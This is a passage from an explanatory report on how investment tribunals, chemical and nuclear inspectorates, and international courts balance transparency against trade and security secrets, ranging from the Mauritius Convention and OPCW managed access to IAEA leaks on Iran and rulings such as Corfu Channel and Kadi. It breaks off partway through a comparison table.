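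Article 7 also lets the tribunal delay or prevent publication to protect the integrity of the case. The grounds are interference with evidence, intimidation of witnesses, lawyers or arbitrators, and "comparably exceptional circumstances". According to CCSI, the negotiators could not agree on any other example of such circumstances, which suggests that they meant the exception to be narrow.

### The government's own judgment on security

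The tribunal has much less control over security information. Under article 7, paragraph 5, the respondent government need not publish information whose disclosure "it considers to be contrary to its essential security interests". The word "considers" makes the government's own opinion decisive, so it can withhold information about a radar site without anyone's agreement. A company that wants to keep its production costs confidential has to persuade the tribunal that they are a business secret. The 2011 draft had no equivalent of paragraph 5.

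The exception is available only to the government facing the claim and covers only publication. *Article 7. Exceptions to transparency* (Augsburger, Euler and colleagues, 2015) notes that Article 7 gives no guidance on which evidence a party must hand over to the tribunal. A government that also wants to withhold a document from the arbitrators needs some other legal ground, as it would before an international court.

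CCSI observes that a government would often not file such information, so the exception matters mainly when the government does file it or when the company already has it and files it. CCSI also identifies a safeguard against abuse in article 1, paragraph 6, which requires the tribunal to ensure that transparency prevails over conduct "wholly undermining" the aims of the rules. The negotiators included this provision as a counterweight to the exceptions for governments.

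The safeguard is weak. Withholding one document would hardly undermine transparency "wholly", and the security exception begins with the words "Nothing in these Rules", so on a plain reading it overrides the safeguard too. A tribunal might still resist a government that declared its entire defence a security secret, but the government could reasonably argue that the text allowed this.

### Cost and politics

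Negotiators worried about the expense of transparency and asked ICSID how much public hearings cost. Many delegations also thought that publishing every exhibit would be too burdensome. The rules therefore let the tribunal decide whether to publish exhibits and allow it to show hearings by video link. A person who obtains an exhibit on request may have to pay for copying and shipping, but not for the lawyers who check and redact it. The investor and the state bear that expense, which would be hardest on a poor state.

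Another objection was that openness would turn a legal claim into a political dispute. Arbitration allows a company to pursue a foreign government without involving its home government, and several delegations feared that the home government would take up the claim itself through its right to make submissions. Under the rules, tribunals must guard against this when a government wants to comment on anything beyond the treaty's meaning. The disclosure requirements for outside groups serve a similar purpose by showing whether a supposedly independent group is speaking for one side.

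These rules control who takes part in the case. They cannot stop a campaign outside it, which might make a settlement harder for a government to defend at home. But either side could usually start a campaign under the old system by publishing its own pleadings, which would have given readers only one side's account. CCSI wrote before the rules took effect, so its confidence in them is based on their wording rather than on experience.

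### Reaching the older treaties

By the time the rules took effect, governments had already concluded many investment treaties. They could have amended these one by one, but reopening a treaty can complicate relations with a trading partner. UNCITRAL therefore prepared a single treaty, the United Nations Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration, to apply the rules to the older ones. It is known as the Mauritius Convention because eight states signed it in Mauritius on 17 March 2015, as Modern Ghana's *Mauritius ratifies the United Nations Convention on Transparency* reports.

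The convention covers cases under any arbitration rules, according to a UNCITRAL presentation (2018). This greatly extends its potential reach. ICSID administered 363 cases in the year to June 2026 and helped with only 12 under UNCITRAL's arbitration rules, according to Mondaq's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026*, although other institutions handle UNCITRAL cases too.

The convention can apply in two ways. Switzerland and Cameroon have both joined, so if a Swiss company sued Cameroon under an older treaty between them, the transparency rules would apply even if the company objected. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. If an American company sued Cameroon, Cameroon's membership would be a standing offer to use the rules, which the company could accept or decline. If a Cameroonian company sued the United States, the convention would not apply, though the two sides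 could still agree to use the rules.

An investment treaty normally prevails over the transparency rules if they conflict, but under the text in Lexmea's *Mauritius Convention on Transparency* (2014), it does not when both states have joined the convention. A company also cannot avoid the convention by invoking a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment as good as any other country's investors receive.

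A state can use reservations to exclude a particular investment treaty from the convention or to refuse to apply a later version of the rules. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration* reproduces the EU's reservation about the Energy Charter Treaty. Under this reservation, when the EU acts as respondent in a claim against a member state that has not joined the convention, it will apply the convention only if that member state agrees. The EU's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect in June 2025, but the reservation also covers claims that investors can still bring after a withdrawal.

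### Few ratifications

The convention entered into force on 18 October 2017, six months after Switzerland became the third state to ratify it, following Mauritius and Canada. Cameroon, the Gambia, Australia, Bolivia and Benin ratified next, then Iraq in August 2021. No one else joined until the EU became the tenth party on 25 September 2025, and the convention has bound the EU since 25 March 2026. UNCITRAL's status table (2026) shows no further parties by 1 September 2026.

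Another 15 states have signed but not ratified, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of the 15 are EU members. IISD's *European Council Adopts Mauritius Convention* reported in 2025 that member states were expected to ratify, but none had done so by September 2026. The EU's reservation therefore still applies to claims against any of them.

The slow pace of ratification suggests that governments find it easier to endorse openness in general than to accept it for treaties under which companies can already sue them. In December 2013, the UN General Assembly made a non-binding recommendation to use the rules for older treaties as far as those treaties allowed. But the number of ratifications is an imperfect measure of how open governments are. The United States and Mexico had promised to consent to public hearings in North American cases long before the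 convention existed, yet Mexico has not signed it. Some governments may also have had more urgent legislation to pass.

Low membership limits the convention more than the count of ten parties suggests, because its mandatory route needs both states in a treaty to have joined. Ten parties can form at most

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

pairs, and not every pair has an investment treaty. If all 25 signatories ratified, there would be up to 300 pairs. In the meantime, when one of the ten faces a claim from a company based elsewhere, the company can usually decide whether the convention opens the case.

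## Chemical and nuclear inspections: how inspectors handle trade and military secrets

Unlike investment tribunals and WTO panels, which read secrets that the two sides submit, weapons inspectors enter factories and military sites, where they may learn a secret just by looking around. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both have detailed rules for handling such secrets. The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

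Most chemical inspections take place at ordinary businesses. OPCW (2025) counted 229 inspections in 2024, of which 200 were at industrial sites. The main worry at these sites is that a plant could make ingredients for weapons. Inspectors at both the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a council of governments, which decides what to do about a suspected breach.

### Three grades of chemical secret

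Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so. The Director-General, who heads OPCW's staff, can also make it confidential if a leak could harm that state or the convention. OPCW's revised confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) bars states from using the label to hide a violation and sorts confidential information into three grades.

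| Grade | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the convention, a state or a company | General reports on inspection results, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial harm | Inspection reports, plans for coming inspections, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious harm, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, site photographs, process diagrams, customer lists with quantities |

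A state chooses the confidentiality grade for its own annual declarations of chemicals and plants. The grade determines how a document must be stored and handled, but other parties still have the right to read it. Governments routinely receive one another's declarations, even Highly Protected ones, because they need them to judge compliance. As under the ozone treaty, the safety of a company's secrets therefore depends on how well the receiving governments protect them.

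The public has no comparable right. The Director-General may release general information that does not concern a particular state, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a state, if that state agrees. Releasing almost anything else requires the state's consent or a decision by the member governments. Unclassified documents are not automatically public either. The staff began marking them "OPCW Official" in 2024, according to *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024), which was addressed to the body that handles disputes over leaks.

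States can keep even basic facts out of public reports. Eight states have declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW still calls one of them "a State Party" because it asked for its name to be highly protected. Outside analysts widely identify it as South Korea. Inspectors did verify the destruction of its stockpile, which counts toward the published world total of 72,304 tonnes. The ozone committee, by contrast, names states even when they exceed their limits by tiny amounts.

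### What the staff may see

OPCW staff may read confidential information only if their work requires it, and each job description specifies what the holder may see. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about that state. Staff store information, as far as they can, in a form that does not identify the plant it came from.

Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers the period of employment and the five years after it. The annex separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date. An inspector who left six years ago is no longer bound by the agreement but is still bound by the treaty, which may be harder to enforce in a national court. Managers must also consider how well employees protect secrets when assessing their performance.

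A plant can keep its most sensitive diagrams and photographs locked on its own premises and bring them out for each inspection, so they may never reach the OPCW's offices in The Hague. Inspectors leave with only what they remember, which reduces the risk of loss or leaks, but their colleagues in The Hague cannot recheck the documents later.

### Inside a chemical plant

Under managed access, the host of an inspection may shield sensitive items but must satisfy the inspectors by other means. In the convention, the term applies mainly to challenge inspections, which one party can demand at any site in another party's territory if it suspects a violation. No party had requested one by the end of 2024. In routine inspections too, a state may protect its secrets as it sees fit, provided it still demonstrates compliance.

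Suppose a neighbouring state suspects that a pesticide factory is making nerve agent in one of its buildings. The factory makes no nerve agent, but the building contains a catalyst that competitors want to copy.

1. The host tells the inspectors which equipment, documents and areas are sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The two sides settle how much each inspector may see.
2. Workers remove papers from desks, cover the control panels and log off the computers. The convention's rules for challenge inspections list all of these measures.
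3. The inspectors take samples from the pipes. The host may limit the analysis to whether chemicals relevant to the convention are present or absent, so the inspectors can look for nerve agent without learning the catalyst's composition.
4. The host refuses to open the catalyst chamber. It must then make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for example by letting one inspector look inside or by showing that the pipes leading to the chamber could not carry the necessary ingredients.
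5. Before the inspectors leave, the host receives copies of what they have collected. They may not take away information that the host considers confidential and has no copy of, unless it consents.

Dust on an inspector's clothes can also reveal what a factory makes. The confidentiality policy therefore allows a host to ask inspectors to change clothes, leave personal belongings outside or clean their equipment more thoroughly. If nothing else works, inspectors can leave the equipment at the site. These measures must not delay or obstruct the inspection.

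If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant after consulting the host government, the host has no right to object when they include it in their preliminary findings. But a determined host could offer weak alternatives to access and insist that they were reasonable. The inspectors could then report only that the suspicion remained, and the member governments would have to decide how to interpret the refusal of access.

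NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, tells government escorts in its guidance to protect a plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection. A challenge inspection may also include an observer from the state that requested it, if the host state agrees. The requesting state is then responsible for making sure its observer keeps information confidential, and it must have penalties in place for any disclosure.

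### Who answers for a leak

If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate. During the investigation, a staff member under suspicion can be suspended or lose access to files. The Director-General then writes a full report for those directly involved and a version with the secrets removed, which any party may request. Current staff face disciplinary measures, while former staff may receive a written censure, lose financial benefits or be banned from working for the OPCW again. For a serious breach, the Director-General can lift the person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

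If OPCW staff leak a company's confidential process, the company has little hope of compensation from the organisation, because the annex exempts it from liability for breaches by its staff. The company would have to sue the individual or persuade its government to act. This is a significant gap in a system that asks companies to admit inspectors, since an inspector's salary would hardly cover the loss of a valuable trade secret.

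The Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over leaks. According to the OPCW, its 20 members are nominated by governments but serve in a personal capacity, and have backgrounds in fields such as law, data security and the chemical industry. The commission can also hear disputes that two states choose to bring to it or that the full conference of the parties refers to it. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, though two states can agree in advance to accept a binding decision.

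No one had brought a dispute to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission by May 2016, according to OPCW (2016). Its members practise on invented cases, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which serves as the commission's registry, helped with the exercise in 2024. The lack of disputes could mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, that leaks go unnoticed, or that governments prefer to complain privately. Governments also mishandle information. The OPCW recorded 25 incidents of errors by states in 2023 and 10 in 2024, after training for national officials.

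The best-known leak from the OPCW exposed an internal engineering assessment rather than a trade secret. The assessment, which appeared online in 2019, examined the 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria. It argued that people had probably placed two gas cylinders by hand, whereas the OPCW's published report supported the view that the cylinders had fallen from the air. An investigation for the Director-General concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General said that they were not whistle-blowers and that their views lacked evidence. Their supporters replied that the organisation had suppressed a scientific disagreement.

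The breach procedure could establish who had disclosed what, but it was poorly suited to settling the argument about the cylinders. An inspector who believes a public report is wrong has no right under the policy to publish the contrary evidence, and with good reason, because such evidence may identify witnesses. But readers who learn of a disagreement only through a leak will wonder what else they have not seen. The OPCW could reduce that suspicion by publishing a summary of serious technical dissent and its reasons for rejecting it, much as the Kyoto committee attaches dissenting members' explanations to its reports.

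### Nuclear safeguards and the published summary

Since the IAEA was founded in 1957, its statute has forbidden staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Its 1972 model agreement for states without nuclear weapons also limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs. Under the agreement, the agency may pass details to its Board of Governors, a council of 35 states, and to staff who need them for their work. It may publish even summary figures on a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree.

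A state can also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises. The agency then has no copy, but the state must keep the designs available for another look. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for wider inspections, allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, or to meet safety and security requirements. Managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden at the site. A centrifuge factory, for example, may cover its rotors while inspectors check that the number of machines and the pipework match the declared use.

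The agency then reports its findings in different detail to different readers. Inspectors and analysts have the measurements. The Board receives an annual report on safeguards in all countries and separate reports on difficult cases such as Iran. These reports are restricted unless the Board releases them. The public receives the Safeguards Statement, a yearly summary that lists states in groups by the strength of the agency's conclusion but omits the measurements behind it. For some states, the agency concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, while for others it can say this only about the material they declared.

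Readers must take more on trust in an IAEA summary than in the ozone committee's published totals, because they cannot redo any of the IAEA's arithmetic. Unlike refrigerant data, however, exact quantities and locations of nuclear material could help thieves if published, and design details could help a government that wants a bomb.

### Iran and the reports that do not stay restricted

The restriction on country reports has largely failed in Iran's case. News agencies usually obtain the reports within hours of governments receiving them. In November 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, posted one of these reports, which had a long annex on Iran's suspected weapons work, before the Board met to discuss it. When another was circulated on 31 May 2025, journalists reported the same day that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60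 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

Dozens of governments receive each report, so the IAEA can rarely tell who leaked it, and it has no power to punish a government that did. Iran has long objected to these leaks. They let independent experts check the agency's reasoning and make it harder for the Board to ignore an awkward report. But they are a poor substitute for publication, because the leaker chooses the timing and can brief reporters on how to read the text before Iran has replied.

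Iran's more serious accusation is that the IAEA exposes Iranian scientists to assassins. After a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012, Iran told the UN Security Council that his killers might have used information from UN bodies, including information from IAEA interviews. Later that year hackers published contact details from an old IAEA server for scientists who had worked with the agency. In June 2025 Iranian media alleged that the agency had passed scientists' names to Israel. The allegation rested on documents that Iranian intelligence claimed to have taken from Israel, so outsiders could not easily check it.

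Leaks of reports to the Board do not prove this accusation. A report that circulates among governments normally covers material, sites and unanswered questions, while a list of interviewees would be kept in much more restricted files. Spies could also identify scientists from conferences, journals or their own sources. But a state under inspection cannot verify that the agency's files are secure, and if it wants to keep inspectors out, it has a motive to claim they are not.

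On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of enabling the attack with his report, and on 2 July an Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding information about its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. The uranium's location had become a military secret, because Iran could fear that anyone who learned it might help plan another strike.

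### A machine that answers yes or no

Nuclear warheads are even harder to inspect because their owners cannot show inspectors the shape or exact composition of the parts. States with nuclear weapons have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help others build them. In September 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find out whether the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

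Their solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only the information that both sides have agreed to reveal. The plutonium stays in a sealed container. Detectors record its gamma rays and neutrons, and a computer inside a locked enclosure compares the results with agreed limits. The raw measurements never leave the enclosure, and inspectors see only a green or red light for each of three questions.

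- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is it of weapons grade? The test is whether there is less than about one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. Gamma rays of different energies reveal the ratio.
- Does its mass exceed an agreed minimum? The computer calculates this from the neutrons together with the ratio.

Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and the container holds 3.7. The inspectors see a green light and learn only that the mass exceeds 2 kilograms. The minimum has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could change it would soon find the secret. If the mass were somewhere between 0 and 8 kilograms, each well-chosen test would halve the range. After five tests, the inspector would know the mass to within

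8 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.25 kilograms.

The host feared that the machine might contain a hidden transmitter or memory, and the inspectors feared that the host had programmed it to show green whatever it measured. The designers used simple, well-documented parts, a shielded enclosure, and a switch that cut the power if anyone opened the door. Inspectors could test the machine on unclassified plutonium whose mass and composition they already knew. If there were several identical copies, they could also pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart.

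Random selection protects the inspectors only if the host cannot swap machines afterwards, so both sides also need seals and cameras, and even then neither can be certain. The inspectors should take apart an unused copy, because the host's engineers would worry about inspectors taking home a machine that had measured a real weapon part. The green lights show that the container holds at least a certain amount of the right kind of plutonium, but they cannot prove that it came from a warhead.

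In September 2002 the three sides declared their work complete. They had also prepared a model legal agreement, but neither government signed one with the IAEA. The leaders who had launched the initiative were out of office, and the two governments had not decided which material to submit or whether they could later take it back. Better equipment would not have settled these political questions, although the engineering was also far from finished in 2002. Russian and American laboratories kept developing the technology and demonstrated a device in the Russian city of Sarov in 2009.

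### Why governments share intelligence with inspectors

Secrecy can also help an inspectorate get more evidence. A government with spies or satellites may know about a hidden plant but keep quiet because publication would reveal how it found out. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that an international body can help if it can receive such intelligence, act on it and keep it from spreading.

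At a closed meeting in 1993, for example, the United States showed the IAEA's Board satellite images of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. The Board then demanded access to the sites. Because the meeting was closed, governments without their own satellites could judge the evidence without the United States publicly revealing how sharp its pictures were.

To test the argument more broadly, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA and examined all known cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons. They compared the periods before and after the early 1990s, when the agency became better able to protect intelligence. States shared more intelligence in the later period, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

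The increase in sharing fits their argument well, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. The Cold War had just ended, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 had made governments more willing both to share intelligence and to demand stronger inspections. With only one agency and one main period of reform to study, it is difficult to separate the effect of better secrecy from everything else that changed. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that the states with the best intelligence gain influence over whom the agency investigates, and that the public cannot see them using that influence.

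Secrets can also pass from inspectors to intelligence services. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the UN inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Security Council replaced the commission later that year. An inspectorate that works closely with intelligence services therefore needs to show the inspected state that it receives information from them but gives them none.

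### Public blame for chemical attacks in Syria

The OPCW took a much more public approach to chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018 its member states told the staff to identify those responsible, and the organisation created an Investigation and Identification Team, which publishes reports that name the perpetrators. In January 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders in Douma, killing 43 people. It released its fifth report on 22 January 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, an online catalogue.

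The staff also report every month on the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons programme. These reports, such as OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), go to the Executive Council and the UN Security Council.

Publishing the findings made sense here because the attacks had happened in public, survivors wanted an answer, and Syria and Russia publicly disputed almost every finding. A confidential report would have done little to counter their denials. The team could also build much of its case from interviews, samples, videos and munition fragments, which are easier to describe publicly than a spy's identity or a satellite's capabilities. It still withheld the names of witnesses, who could have faced revenge.

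The IAEA usually looks for hidden activity, while the Syria team was investigating known attacks, so comparing them is not a clean test of openness against secrecy. A body can also combine the two by accepting secret leads and then looking for evidence it can publish. Readers of the resulting report can check the published evidence, but not whether an intelligence service chose which attack the investigators examined first.

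In April 2021, a year after the team's first report, the parties suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. The government continued to deny responsibility. When it fell in December 2024, the OPCW's staff were still trying to establish the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW then began preparing to send experts back and spoke with the new authorities before the end of the month.

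## International courts and evidence that states keep secret

Weapons inspectors can sometimes replace a secret with a measurement, as the information barrier does with its green lights. A court usually needs the document itself, and an international court has no police to seize it. In four rulings between 1949 and 2013, judges had to decide how to proceed without it. Britain withheld naval orders and Canada withheld the terms of a loan in cases where each was the accused state. In a war crimes case, the secret belonged to Croatia, which was not on trial, and in a case about terrorism sanctions, it belonged to the accusers.

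### The naval orders that Britain withheld

On 22 October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states. Albania replied that the British squadron had violated its sovereignty. Warships may pass through such a strait in peacetime if their passage is "innocent", so the squadron's purpose mattered.

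One of the ships' commanders had reported making the most of the chance to study Albanian defences at close range, and he referred to orders known as XCU. The ICJ (1949) asked Britain for the orders. Britain's representative refused, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about them.

The judges decided that the refusal could not support any conclusion different from what the events suggested. The ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal position, and had not opened fire even after the explosions. Britain's representative had also told the Court that the orders covered only what to do if the Albanians fired. The judges found, by 14 votes to 2, that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

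Britain later released the orders to its national archives. In *The Corfu Channel Case*, Carty (2004) compared them with the government's internal letters from 1948. The Attorney General, Hartley Shawcross, had written that the navy sailed "with the deliberate intention of trailing our coats", meaning to provoke a reaction. The Foreign Office's legal adviser noted that the navy had chosen targets in advance. He thought the orders might suggest that the main purpose was to see whether the Albanians would fire, and added that "the impression which these documents give is the truth."

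Shawcross at first wanted to disclose the orders, because a refusal would look worse. By the end of October he believed that Britain would probably lose its damages if it disclosed them. The Admiralty advised letting the Court judge Britain's intentions from the ships' conduct, and the prime minister agreed. Carty concludes that the officials feared losing the case, not a breach of security. They had even discussed handing over the orders with the sensitive passages removed.

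Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary, since the judges accepted that a voyage to test Albania's attitude could be innocent. But the papers also showed that Britain had flown reconnaissance over Albania, which it had denied before the UN Security Council, so disclosure might still have hurt its case.

The ICJ was more willing to draw inferences against Albania. It held Albania responsible for the explosions partly because the mines were laid while Albania was keeping a close watch on the strait. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as proof. The judges unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only the most powerful states could use a right to collect evidence by force.

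### One judge and no transcript

Croatia relied on the Corfu Channel case in 1997, when it refused to give military documents to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council had created to try war crimes. Prosecutors wanted the documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, and a judge had issued a subpoena to Croatia and its defence minister. Croatia argued that only a state can determine its own security needs.

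The ICTY appeals judges rejected this argument on three grounds. The ICJ's statute had allowed it only to ask for Britain's orders, whereas the tribunal's statute obliged states to comply. The tribunal's statute also contained no exception for national security. Finally, war crimes trials often depend on military records, which may prove who commanded the troops and what the commander knew. If states could withhold these records at will, the tribunal could not do its work.

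The judges nevertheless accepted that some security concerns were legitimate, and they suggested a procedure.

1. The tribunal considers whether the state has cooperated in good faith.
2. The state shows the documents to a single judge. It supplies certified translations if necessary, so that the tribunal's translators need not see them.
3. The judge examines the documents in a closed hearing without the opposing side, and nobody makes a transcript.
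4. The judge returns any document that is irrelevant or whose sensitivity outweighs its relevance. The tribunal keeps no copy.
5. The state may black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official explains the reasons in a signed affidavit.
6. In exceptional cases, the state may keep back one or two very sensitive documents of little relevance. The responsible minister must swear that he has personally examined them, describe them briefly and give the reasons for withholding them.

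If the minister's reasons did not satisfy the judge, the trial judges could find that the state had broken its obligations and have the finding sent to the Security Council, because the tribunal could not punish a state. The appeals judges quashed the original subpoena because the tribunal could not give binding orders to a minister acting for his government. The prosecutor could ask for a new order addressed to Croatia alone.

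Under this procedure, a judge would have read the orders and caught a bluff like Britain's. But the judge has to decide what is relevant without hearing from the defence, which may see a use for a document that looks unimportant. Blaškić's own case shows how much such records can matter. The tribunal sentenced him to 45 years in prison in 2000. Croatia then opened archives it had kept closed, and in 2004 the appeals judges, who had much new evidence, reduced the sentence to nine years.

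*International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) describes the Rome Statute, the treaty by which governments created the permanent International Criminal Court, as more protective of state secrets than the Blaškić ruling. Under article 72, the judges may draw an inference about a disputed fact when a state withholds a requested document on security grounds. But if the state is not on trial, the inference may harm a defendant who had no control over the document.

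### What a refusal proves

An adverse inference is easier to justify when the accused government itself withholds the evidence. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body considered such a refusal by Canada. Brazil claimed that a Canadian export credit agency had subsidised the sale of regional aircraft to the airline ASA. The panel that first heard the dispute asked Canada for the financing terms. Canada refused, saying that Brazil had not yet made out its case and that the panel's procedures would not protect business secrets well enough.

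In its report, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel may need information to decide whether the complainant has a case, and the accused government cannot make that decision for it. Canada had itself requested the secrecy procedures, and it later asked the Appellate Body to use them on appeal. The WTO agreement says only that a government "should" respond to a panel's requests, but the Appellate Body read this as a duty because a government could otherwise take control of the fact-finding by refusing to answer.

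The Appellate Body also confirmed that panels may draw adverse inferences, which it described as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not punishment. In this case, the panel had no reason to doubt that the financing terms existed and mattered to Brazil's claim. Canada apparently had the terms, which were not public, and had no valid excuse for withholding them.

Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had supplied too little other evidence that the financing was cheaper than a commercial loan. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it found no legal error in the panel's decision. It advised panels to warn governments during a case that refusing to provide information may count against them.

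How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent government would also refuse. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is in breach, and that a state in breach would refuse to open its files 90 percent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 60 percent of the time, because it has real military secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a breach only to

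(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27 percent.

Now suppose the committee offers an inspection so secure that an innocent state would refuse only 10 percent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a refusal raises the probability to about 69 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a committee should offer secure inspection before it draws an inference, since a refusal is more informative after such an offer.

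### The trade exception for security information

Canada was protecting mainly commercial information. A government with a military secret could invoke Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main agreement on goods. Under that article, the agreement does not require a government to supply information if it considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests" (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). Unlike the security exception in UNCITRAL's transparency rules, Article XXI(a) could let a government keep the information from the panel as well as from the public.

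Recent panels have ruled mainly on the neighbouring clause, Article XXI(b), which covers actions that a government considers necessary for its security in listed circumstances, such as a war or another emergency in international relations. Russia invoked the clause to defend restrictions on Ukrainian goods passing through its territory. The WTO (2019) panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed, and it ruled for Russia because it found that one did. Third World Network reported that panels in 2022 rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs.

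These rulings do not settle how panels should treat withheld information. Clause (a) has no list of circumstances for a panel to review, and panels have not explicitly decided how a refusal under it affects a government's security defence. The government could argue that an adverse inference would penalise it for using a right. The complainant could reply that an inference is not a penalty, as the Appellate Body held in Canada's case, and that a government claiming an emergency still has to prove it. This reply is more convincing when the government needs the secret to support its own defence than when the complainant wants to use the refusal to prove a breach. Russia's case did not fully test the point, because Russia's conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge.

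### Secret evidence behind sanctions

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, could not see the evidence against him. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, after a request from the United States, and the EU froze his assets. He won a first case in the EU courts in 2008. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the EU's list. The Commission had no evidence beyond the summary.

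In July 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union set out how judges should review such a listing. The EU must give the person at least the summary of reasons and examine his reply impartially. If he goes to court, the EU must substantiate at least one reason that is sufficient by itself, and he does not have to prove his innocence. The judges may request confidential evidence, and the EU cannot withhold it from them on the grounds that it is secret.

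The judges then decide whether there are good grounds for keeping the evidence from the person.

- If there are not, the EU can disclose the evidence to him or do without it. The judges ignore whatever it still withholds.
- If there are, the judges look for a compromise such as a summary. They also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because he could not answer it.

A summary could state that someone saw the person give money to a particular group in March 1999, without identifying the witness. He could then rebut the claim by showing that he was in hospital that month. A summary that accused him only of "supporting extremists" would give him nothing specific to rebut. The EU judges made a similar distinction in Kadi's case. They found the claim that his Albanian firms had channelled money to extremists too vague, because it did not identify the firms, the dates or the extremists.

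The other allegations were specific enough, but the EU could not substantiate them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013) reports the ruling that the EU may not impose restrictions on Kadi without evidence of his involvement in terrorism. The judges did not blame the Commission for failing to disclose papers it had never received. But if the UN committee or one of its members withholds the evidence, the EU may be unable to defend the listing.

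Kadi's case did not test the rules on confidential evidence because the EU had no such evidence to show the judges. European Sanctions' legal commentary *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the judgment leaves another gap by giving the listed person no role when the judges decide whether secrecy is justified.

### Advocates with security clearance

Some national courts let a security-cleared advocate read secret evidence and argue for the party who may not see it. Britain introduced these lawyers, known as special advocates, in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security.

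A special advocate can discuss the case freely with the excluded person before reading the secret file. After reading it, the advocate normally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. In the closed hearing, the advocate can argue that the government should disclose more and can challenge the evidence that remains secret.

The main criticism is that the advocate cannot ask the person about the evidence that matters most. Suppose the secret file contains a report that he met an arms dealer in Istanbul on 3 May. He may have been at his sister's wedding in Leeds that day, but the advocate cannot mention the date to find out. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A and Others v United Kingdom* that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Advocates therefore work best when the person also receives a good summary of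 the allegations. A state accused before an international body would have the same difficulty, because the advocate might need the state's engineers to explain a satellite image that they were not allowed to see.

### What each remedy gives to whom

The table compares the remedies. In the Corfu Channel and Canadian cases, the accused state also held the secret evidence, so the first two columns describe the same government for each case.

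| Remedy | The accused | The state holding the secret | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the refusal | Benefits if the secret is its own and would have proved a breach | Keeps the document at no cost | Learns only that the document exists |
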